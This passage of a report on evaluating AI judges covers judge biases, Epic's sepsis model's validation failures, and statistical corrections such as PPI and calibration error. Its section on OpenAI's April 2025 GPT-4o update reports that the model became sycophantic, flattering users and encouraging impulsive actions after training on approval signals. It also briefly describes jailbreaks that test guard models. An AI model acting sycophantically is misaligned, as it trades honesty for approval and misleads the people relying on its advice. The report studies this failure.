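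Most of these differences can't be attributed to distribution shift, because nobody outside the developers knows how closely each dataset resembles the models' training data. Some of the public datasets may have been part of that data. The two sets of instruction-following cases offer a better comparison, because the task is the same and only the kind of case changes. Both models had a lower κ on the cases designed to mislead, but the drop was much larger for Mixtral-8x22B.

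On graded tasks, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, though they call this speculative. The models also agreed more closely with people on human-written text than on machine-written text. Both comparisons combine different datasets, so differences between the tasks could explain part of each gap. The results are still a reason for caution, since developers often want an expert opinion on machine-written text.

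The JUDGE-BENCH models are now old, and newer judges are probably better on many of these tasks, but some recent models are still uneven. In the healthcare review, GPT-5.2 agreed with experts on 66% of items when matching biomedical terms to concepts using four fine-grained labels, the lowest rate in the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6's results differ even more between unaltered and altered concepts. Agreement also varied widely between universities when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked assignments. The studies use different tasks and reference standards, so their results don't give a single current accuracy for frontier judges.

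### Position, length and self-preference

Some well-known biases don't require unfamiliar inputs. A judge with position bias tends to favour answers in a particular position, such as the first. A judge with length bias favours longer answers, and one with self-preference favours its own answers or those from related models. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues lists all three, along with common remedies such as randomising the order of answers, hiding which model wrote them and controlling their length.

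Developers can test for position bias without human labels by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the verdict changes, the content of the answers can't be the reason. Singh and colleagues built this check into their measure of consistent accuracy.

Suppose a judge compares two equally good systems. It decides on content in 75% of comparisons and picks the first answer in the rest, so a system whose answer is always shown first wins 62.5% of the time. Randomising the order removes this advantage from the totals, but a quarter of the individual verdicts are still arbitrary. Weng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even frontier models were inconsistent in about 25% of difficult cases, although answer order may not have caused all of the inconsistency.

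Length bias may cause few visible errors on familiar data, where longer answers often are better. The same bias can cause many errors when that association changes, as it did for the reward models that had learned to prefer short responses.

Testing for self-preference requires human ratings of answers from several model families. If d is the judge's mark minus the human mark, then

self-preference = average d for the judge's own family − average d for other families

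The subtraction is necessary because a lenient judge overrates everything. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o overrated GPT-4.1's judgment by 51 points, Claude's by 60 and Bielik's by 77. It overrated the model from its own developer least, which is the opposite of self-preference. One judgment from each model is far too few to draw a general conclusion, but the example shows that a high mark for a related model does not by itself establish self-preference.

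Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that judges' lower agreement with people on machine-written text may reflect a preference for such text. But judges that marked it too harshly would also disagree with people more often, so lower agreement alone doesn't show which way the errors go.

### How much agreement is enough

Experts disagree with one another, so it is unreasonable to expect a judge to agree perfectly with any one of them. In the safety conversations, the human upper bound was only 0.27. The choice of reference can also change a judge's apparent accuracy. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is very easy when experts disagree, since on a yes-or-no verdict any answer will then match one of them.

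Disagreement among human experts is a weaker defence of an LLM judge's error when the error concerns a fact. Examiners may reasonably differ over how many marks a legal argument deserves, but not over whether a provision exists. A developer can separate the two kinds of error by having experts note specific factual mistakes as well as give an overall mark.

Asking judges to reason step by step might also help, since it may make them less likely to rely on an argument's style. Bavaresco and colleagues asked models to reason before giving a verdict and found no reliable improvement. The models they tested were not designed to reason at length by default, so the result may not apply to newer ones. The healthcare review associates step-by-step prompts with less variable verdicts, but these aren't necessarily more accurate. Alloula and colleagues cite an earlier test in which judges had to take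 account of supplied context. The best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, barely reached 55% accuracy.

A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can tolerate many errors from a judge if its error rates are the same for both systems. Suppose that 60% of system A's answers and 70% of system B's are acceptable, and that the judge wrongly rejects 15% of good answers and wrongly accepts 15% of bad ones. It will accept 57% of A's answers and 64% of B's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but B is still ahead.

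The ranking can be wrong if the judge makes different errors on different systems. If system A's bad answers are unusually polished and the judge accepts 35% of them, A's acceptance rate rises to 65% and A ranks above B. Testing more answers from each system would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Scoring errors have changed the ranking of systems in some audits but not in others. The scoring engine e-rater overrated Llama's essays by more than two points, but still ranked them below GPT-4o's. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o placed Bielik last, as the committee did, but ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, which the committee had ranked higher. In the coin-flip audit, the attack that appeared most successful was the least successful after correction. A developer who wants to rank systems therefore needs human labels for a sample of outputs from each one, because high average agreement across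 all of them could hide a bias in favour of one.

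## Case reports from deployed systems

A case report describes what happened when people relied on a system in practice, whereas an audit tests the system on cases that researchers choose. The GRE study is close to a case report because it tested e-rater, a testing company's own essay-scoring engine. But the researchers supplied the machine-written essays that e-rater overrated, so the study doesn't show how often such essays reach a real exam. Corsi and colleagues' comparison of universities was also a research test. Two failures in everyday use are better documented, one involving a hospital warning system for sepsis and the other an update to ChatGPT.

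### A warning system for sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

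Epic built its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The model is a penalised logistic regression. It adds up weighted features of the patient's record and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function. The penalty keeps the weights small during training. The model is linear apart from the sigmoid, so nonlinearity in the learned rule can't explain its errors.

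The training labels depended on what clinicians had noticed. Karandeep Singh, who led the first independent study of the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Epic dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Friedl and colleagues' distinction between the true answer and the evaluator's belief applies here, because the labels recorded when clinicians recognised sepsis, whereas hospitals wanted to know when patients were developing it.

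*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, on patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The study compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, several years after Epic collected the training data. It also used a different definition of sepsis, based on criteria used by two federal agencies. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

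Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about 88% were false alarms, and the model missed 67% of all sepsis cases. If clinicians had reassessed patients after every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments for each case found.

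Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed, but not to 183 of the patients it flagged. These figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the cases that clinicians treated promptly but only 21% of the others, where a warning would have helped most. The promptly treated cases may have been easier for both clinicians and the model to recognise, or the model may have been responding partly to traces of the clinicians' decisions.

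### Predictions made after the doctors had acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the second possibility on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. Sensitivity in the table is the share of sepsis cases the model flagged.

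| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order for treatment or tests | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate measurements before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When the researchers removed every prediction made after such an order, the sepsis prediction model ranked patients no better than chance.

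The version of the model in this study used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order could therefore be a proxy feature, predicting sepsis well because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, describes this as a suspicion in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and the accuracy figures can't prove it. Early predictions also use less information about the patient.

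The scoring method may also account for part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score each patient received before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Patients without sepsis therefore usually had many more chances to receive a high score, which could pull the AUC below 0.5 even if the model had some ability to predict sepsis early.

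### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, arguing that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, whereas a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

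The argument about the threshold applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Raising the threshold would also have increased the share of missed cases beyond 67%. A hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged hospitalisations for each of the 183 patients it reached. Some hospitals might accept that, given how dangerous untreated sepsis is.

Epic has a stronger argument about local checks. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) describes a tool that lets each health system measure the model's accuracy on its own patients, and names two organisations that saw fewer sepsis deaths after adopting such models. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, written by people who introduced Epic's warning system at their hospital, describes a study that assigned about 600 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care with the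 warnings. Pharmacists also received the warnings, and patients in the warning group received antibiotics sooner. The pharmacists may have contributed as much to this benefit as the model did, but the study shows that a model with many false alarms can still be useful when staff organise their work around it.

Singh attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset, and did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. If he is right, this is partly a case of concept shift, because the rule for what counts as sepsis changed between training and testing.

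### Hospital, definition and mix of patients

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, differs from the first in several ways. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and can represent non-linear rules. Each hospital system trains it further on its own records, and its labels follow Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and suspected infection. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study therefore can't have prompted the project, although it may have influenced the result.

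*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition throughout. The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 at one system to 0.84 at another. Because the model and the definition were the same at every system, differences between hospitals can be enough to produce a gap as large as the one between Michigan's figure and Epic's.

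The second version did better than the first at every site. The table shows its results when the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Median stay, days | AUC | Threshold needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.9 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1.25 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.2 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
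| MetroHealth | 0.2 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Even with local training, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The AUC was highest where most visits were short. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, and that Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated patients. Short visits also make patients easier to rank by risk, because someone with a sprained ankle clearly belongs below someone with sepsis.

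Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give figures for this effect in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians. With Sepsis-3 as the definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. More than two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these raised the overall figure. The 2021 Michigan study counted only hospitalisations, which made its test harder than one that also included patients who were not admitted.

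Dutta and colleagues also applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under one based on the rules for reporting hospital quality. Changing the definition alone can therefore change the AUC by 0.09, more than half the difference between 0.63 and the middle of Epic's reported range. The AUC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they discarded predictions made after a doctor first ordered a lactate test, but it did not fall when they discarded those made after the first order for a blood culture or antibiotic.

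The hospital, the mix of patients, the definition, and the timing of predictions all affect the measured accuracy, and any of them could explain much of the 2021 result. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed at Michigan.

### An outcome that someone could count

The researchers could count the sepsis model's errors because hospitals record what happens to patients. Essay graders and chatbot developers have no such record. Even so, whether a patient counts as having sepsis depends partly on human judgement. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients whom nobody suspected or treated do not count as cases. An alert could also lead a doctor to take those steps, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second version was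 introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

No independent evaluation of Epic's model appeared until about three years after its release, even though hospitals had the necessary records all along. According to Healthcare Innovation, Singh became interested after his health system asked him to chair a committee on machine learning. He learned that the system had a licence for the model and that nobody independent had checked Epic's claims. A nurse who responds to a false alarm can see the error, but a missed case produces no alert. Measuring the overall error rate requires comparing thousands of scores with outcomes.

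After publication, the original model remained in use at more than 100 healthcare organisations as of August 2025, compared with 95 for the second version, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues cite. The original had an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four systems, which suggests it may work acceptably at some of these organisations, but each would have to check.

### A chatbot update that flattered its users

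In the second case, the system at fault was GPT-4o, a generator, and the judge was the reward signals used to train it. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the GPT-4o update's release. It is the company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders had no access to the training runs.

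OpenAI first trained such models to imitate good responses written by people or by other models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measured whether responses were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's written principles and liked by users. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

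The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over honesty. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI regarded this as a safety concern, partly because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run it on fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

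The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knows first-hand what it changed, what its test results were and when it acted. It also knows that none of its release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The lack of such a test is enough to explain why the offline evaluations passed.

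Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is much less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial but may have contributed to the problem together. It believed that their combined effect had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation with more confidence, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

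Two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. In an invented example, a flattering answer loses 1 point under the original reward, and each of two new signals adds 0.6 points to it. With either signal alone, the answer still loses 0.4 points overall and training discourages flattery, but with both it gains 0.2 points and training encourages flattery. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would approve both.

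OpenAI's explanation could be right, but its account includes no experiment that would confirm it. One test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and measure how sycophantic the resulting model is. Repeating the training without each of the other changes in turn would show whether the thumbs signal mattered more than they did.

The A/B tests are some evidence against the simplest overoptimisation explanation, in which the reward merely overestimated how much users would like the new responses. If that were the whole problem, real users should have been unimpressed, but they liked the responses. It seems more likely that users' immediate approval was itself a poor measure of a good answer, since a flattered user may press thumbs-up and later regret the advice. But the tests were small and only aggregate measures were reported, so they can't rule out both problems occurring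 at once.

The A/B tests were a weak safeguard for a related reason. Like the new reward signal, they relied on whether users liked a response at the time. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if it has other faults. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' gold reward model could not reveal a mistake that it shared with the proxy.

The expert testers used a different standard, which may be why they noticed something. But their warning was vague. Most had not been looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when its metrics are good. These changes would have stopped this update, but they may also delay good ones, since experienced testers can have doubts about a harmless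 change.

### Frequency and cause

Both systems passed their developers' tests before failing in use. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days because it was visible in a single response and hundreds of millions of people were reading the responses. The sepsis model's weakness was visible only across many patients. An essay grader's errors can be just as hard to see because there is no outcome to check its scores against.

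Two cases can't establish how common such failures are, even for one product. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found three studies of the original sepsis model that could be combined, covering 922,754 cases. Their pooled AUC was 0.65, but almost all the variation between results (99.7%) reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor predictor of performance at any particular hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in published validations of that version range from 0.47 to 0.83.

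The hospitals that publish are also unlikely to be typical. Research hospitals have the staff to do such studies, and they treat the complicated patients on whom the second version of the model did worst. Published results could therefore make the model look worse than it is at an average hospital, or better if hospitals without research staff never adjust the threshold. For chatbots, the public record depends on what users notice and what companies choose to disclose, so an update that made a model slightly more flattering might have gone unreported.

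Researchers learned more from the sepsis case when they kept the model the same and changed the hospital, the definition or the timing. They could do this without seeing inside the model because hospitals keep the scores and the outcomes. An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that hospitals might find more complex models nearly impossible to validate, but researchers have since validated the second version in the same way as the first. Only OpenAI could run the equivalent experiments on GPT-4o, because they require retraining the model.

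## Estimating a judge's error on new data from a small human-labelled sample

Essays and chatbot answers have no recorded outcomes to check a judge against, so developers have to pay people to label a sample. The sample is usually small, and what developers can learn from it depends on how they choose it and what has changed since people labelled it.

### From a pass rate to the share of good answers

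Suppose a judge passes 60% of a system's answers. To work out how many of the answers are good, a developer needs to know two things about the judge. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good answers, the pass rate p is

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

The first term counts good answers that the judge passes, and the second counts bad answers that it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

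θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If a judge has a specificity (q0) of 0.7 and a sensitivity (q1) of 0.9, and it passes 0.6 of the answers, the corrected estimate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, so half of the answers are good. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To use it, a developer has people label a sample of answers that the judge has also assessed, called a calibration set, and estimates q0 and q1 from that sample.

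The same two error rates also work for a system with a different share of good answers, which is a case of label shift. If 80% of its answers are good, the judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of all its answers, and the formula returns 0.8. The precision correction in the coin-flip audit can't be reused this way, because precision changes whenever the share of harmful responses does.

The correction stays accurate when the share of good answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new system writes more polished answers, for example, the judge's specificity on them might fall to 0.5. If half of the answers are still good, the judge passes 0.45 + 0.25 = 70%. A developer who keeps using the old specificity of 0.7 gets a corrected estimate of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, which is hardly closer to the true 50% than the raw pass rate.

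Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction under label shift in a simulation. They kept the true share of good answers in the new data at 0.5 and varied the share in the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased. However, they kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether a real judge's error rates would stay the same. They acknowledge that the length or style of responses could change the error rates, and suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses.

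### Whether the judge is worth using

A small calibration set gives only rough estimates of q0 and q1, so Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, it uses

variance of the estimate = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge assesses, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. In the first example, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 human labels, so running the judge on many more answers would help only a little.

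In simulations with the same error rates and sample sizes, about 95% of these intervals contained the true share, as they should. Intervals calculated from the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. Their average width ranged from 0.18 to 0.27, too wide to separate two models of similar quality.

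The developer could also ignore the judge and use the 200 human labels directly. For a share of 0.5, that gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.57. The corrected interval is wider, so using the judge in this example makes the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge helps. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the judge can assess unlimited answers at no cost, their condition simplifies to

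q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² ≤ θ(1 − θ)

Even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are good, the judge helps only if q is at least 0.85. With a q of 0.9, it helps when between 17% and 83% of the answers are good. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The votes on Chatbot Arena come from individual users, and any inconsistency in them counts as error by the judge, so this may make judges look worse than they are.

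### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how much the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the labelled answers, then subtracts that excess from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers. Suppose people pass 50% of the labelled answers, and the judge passes 62% of the same answers and 60% of the unlabelled ones. The PPI estimate of the human pass rate is then 0.60 − (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.48.

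A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The method picks the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. In this example, that λ is about 0.63 and the estimate is 0.49. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, no method that relies on the same general assumptions is more precise than PPI++. They also prove that ordinary PPI is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect.

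The table compares the methods in the running example, where the true share of good answers is 0.50. It assumes 200 human labels and enough judged answers that their sampling error is negligible. The last two columns show what each method would return on average after a shift.

| Method | 95% margin of error without a shift | Estimate if specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5 after labelling | Estimate if 75% of the labelled answers were good |
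|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Biased (0.60) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.07 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±0.09 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| PPI | ±0.06 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PPI++ | ±0.055 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Without a shift, PPI++ is as precise here as 320 human labels alone. But every method in the table fails under at least one of the two shifts. Labelling a random sample of the new answers makes both PPI and estimates from human labels alone valid, however badly the judge performs. Old labels remain useful only to the extent that the developer can justify assuming that something has stayed the same.

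The choice between methods depends on where the labels come from. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity was robust when the mix of good and bad answers in the calibration set changed. When the mix stayed the same, this correction had a typical error of 0.032, compared with 0.009 for a method that uses the judge's continuous scores.

On real data, using a judge can help very little. Chen and colleagues estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes as labelled, or 41 to 49 votes per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction. By the usual formula, the labelled votes alone would give a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so the judges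 seem to have added little or no precision.

PPI++ should never do worse than human labels alone when samples are large, but this guarantee doesn't cover small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI performs poorly with very few labels, and its software requires at least 15 labelled items, the minimum for the method to run sensibly, before it reports a result. With 15 human labels and a true share of 0.5, the margin of error on those labels alone is about 0.25.

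### Comparing two systems

Developers often want to reuse one calibration set for several systems, which saves labels but assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. If that assumption is wrong, the error in the corrected estimate is larger when Youden's J, defined as q0 + q1 − 1, is smaller. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the running example, the fall in specificity raised the pass rate by 0.10 and the corrected estimate by 0.17, because the formula divides by a J of 0.6. With a J of 0.2, the same rise in the pass rate would add 0.50 to the estimate.

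Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the correction made a comparison much worse. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with a shared calibration set widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

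A developer who had estimated J for each model would have anticipated this problem. But on maths questions, the judge's J did not differ clearly between the two models, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the models were almost exactly equal. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference and its confidence interval, but treats these figures as warnings, not as proof that a comparison is safe. His questions have checkable answers, whereas with essays the developer would also have to allow for errors in the human labels.

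### Three types of stress test

A single estimate of a judge's error does not show which inputs cause it. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test, each of which needs a different kind of data and misses different kinds of error.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups and compares the judge's performance across them. It requires a recorded feature to divide by and enough labels in each group. For example, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, grouped chatbot responses by the model that wrote them. One guard model, a judge that flags unsafe requests or responses, had an F1 score of 31% on responses from Llama 2 and 89% on those from Zephyr. F1 depends on how common unsafe responses are, so part of that gap may come from how often each chatbot responds unsafely rather than from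 the judge's error rates. A stratified test also misses failures on groups that nobody thought to separate or that are absent from the test set.

A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. It needs new labels unless the change doesn't affect the right answers, as is usually the case when spelling errors are added to a factual answer. The GRE study of e-rater was a shifted test. Such a test can show that a judge does badly on the new data, but the average doesn't identify the cause when the data differ in many ways at once, as machine-written essays do from pupils' essays. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

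A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the verdict responds as it should. For example, a school could add 200 words of repetition to each essay and see whether the grades rise. The school needs no human grades for this, but it must be confident that the repetition didn't improve the essays. D'Amour and colleagues' test of gender and professions worked similarly. A contrastive test measures consistency, so a judge that gives every essay a B would pass. It also checks only for the shortcut its designer had in mind. The edit may also introduce other changes, for example an awkward transition that would lower a careful grader's mark.

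### Expected calibration error

Some developers act on a judge's confidence as well as its verdicts, for example by accepting an answer only if the judge is 90% sure. They need to know whether the judge is calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

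Here n_k is the number of verdicts in group k and N is the total. The following invented example has 100 verdicts.

| Group | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% sure | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70% to 80% sure | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 90% to 100% sure | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, and three quarters of it comes from the most confident verdicts. This judge is overconfident, but the ECE would be the same if the judge were underconfident by equal amounts.

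A low ECE doesn't mean a judge is useful. The judge in the table was right 71 times out of 100, so if it had stated 71% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, even though its confidence wouldn't have helped distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. ECE is also unreliable in small samples. Even for a perfectly calibrated judge, a group of ten verdicts with a true accuracy of 80% will show an average gap of about 10 points between confidence and observed accuracy by chance.

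Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. It penalises both poor calibration and probabilities that don't separate good answers from bad ones.

### How calibration changes on new data

Calibration tends to get worse under distribution shift, and researchers often cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence. Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models, a type of judge, on 12 public datasets. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its possible verdicts, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses.

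The averages don't show how widely ECE varied between datasets. Llama-Guard's ECE was 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another, which is possible only if it was often confidently wrong. On responses, its ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on which chatbot wrote them. The datasets' creators also defined harm differently, so concept shift may explain some of the variation.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests rewritten to get past a chatbot's safety training. On these requests, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures are correct, WildGuard must have been much less sure of many correct verdicts than it should have been. An F1 score that high means that at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than that share, so it can't account for most of the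 34.9%. A developer who sent WildGuard's less certain verdicts to human reviewers would have wasted much of the reviewers' time on correct ones.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether developers can calibrate a judge on one task and rely on that calibration for another. They asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including maths, coding and summarising. They then fitted simple corrections to the stated probabilities, including temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit of the stated probability by one constant and adds a second. These corrections normally leave the ranking of answers unchanged, so a judge can keep ranking answers well while its probabilities become badly wrong.

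Platt scaling fitted on an old task had a harm rate of 0.34 on new tasks, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task. The two methods also use different formulas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new labels, but it suggests that even a few can help.

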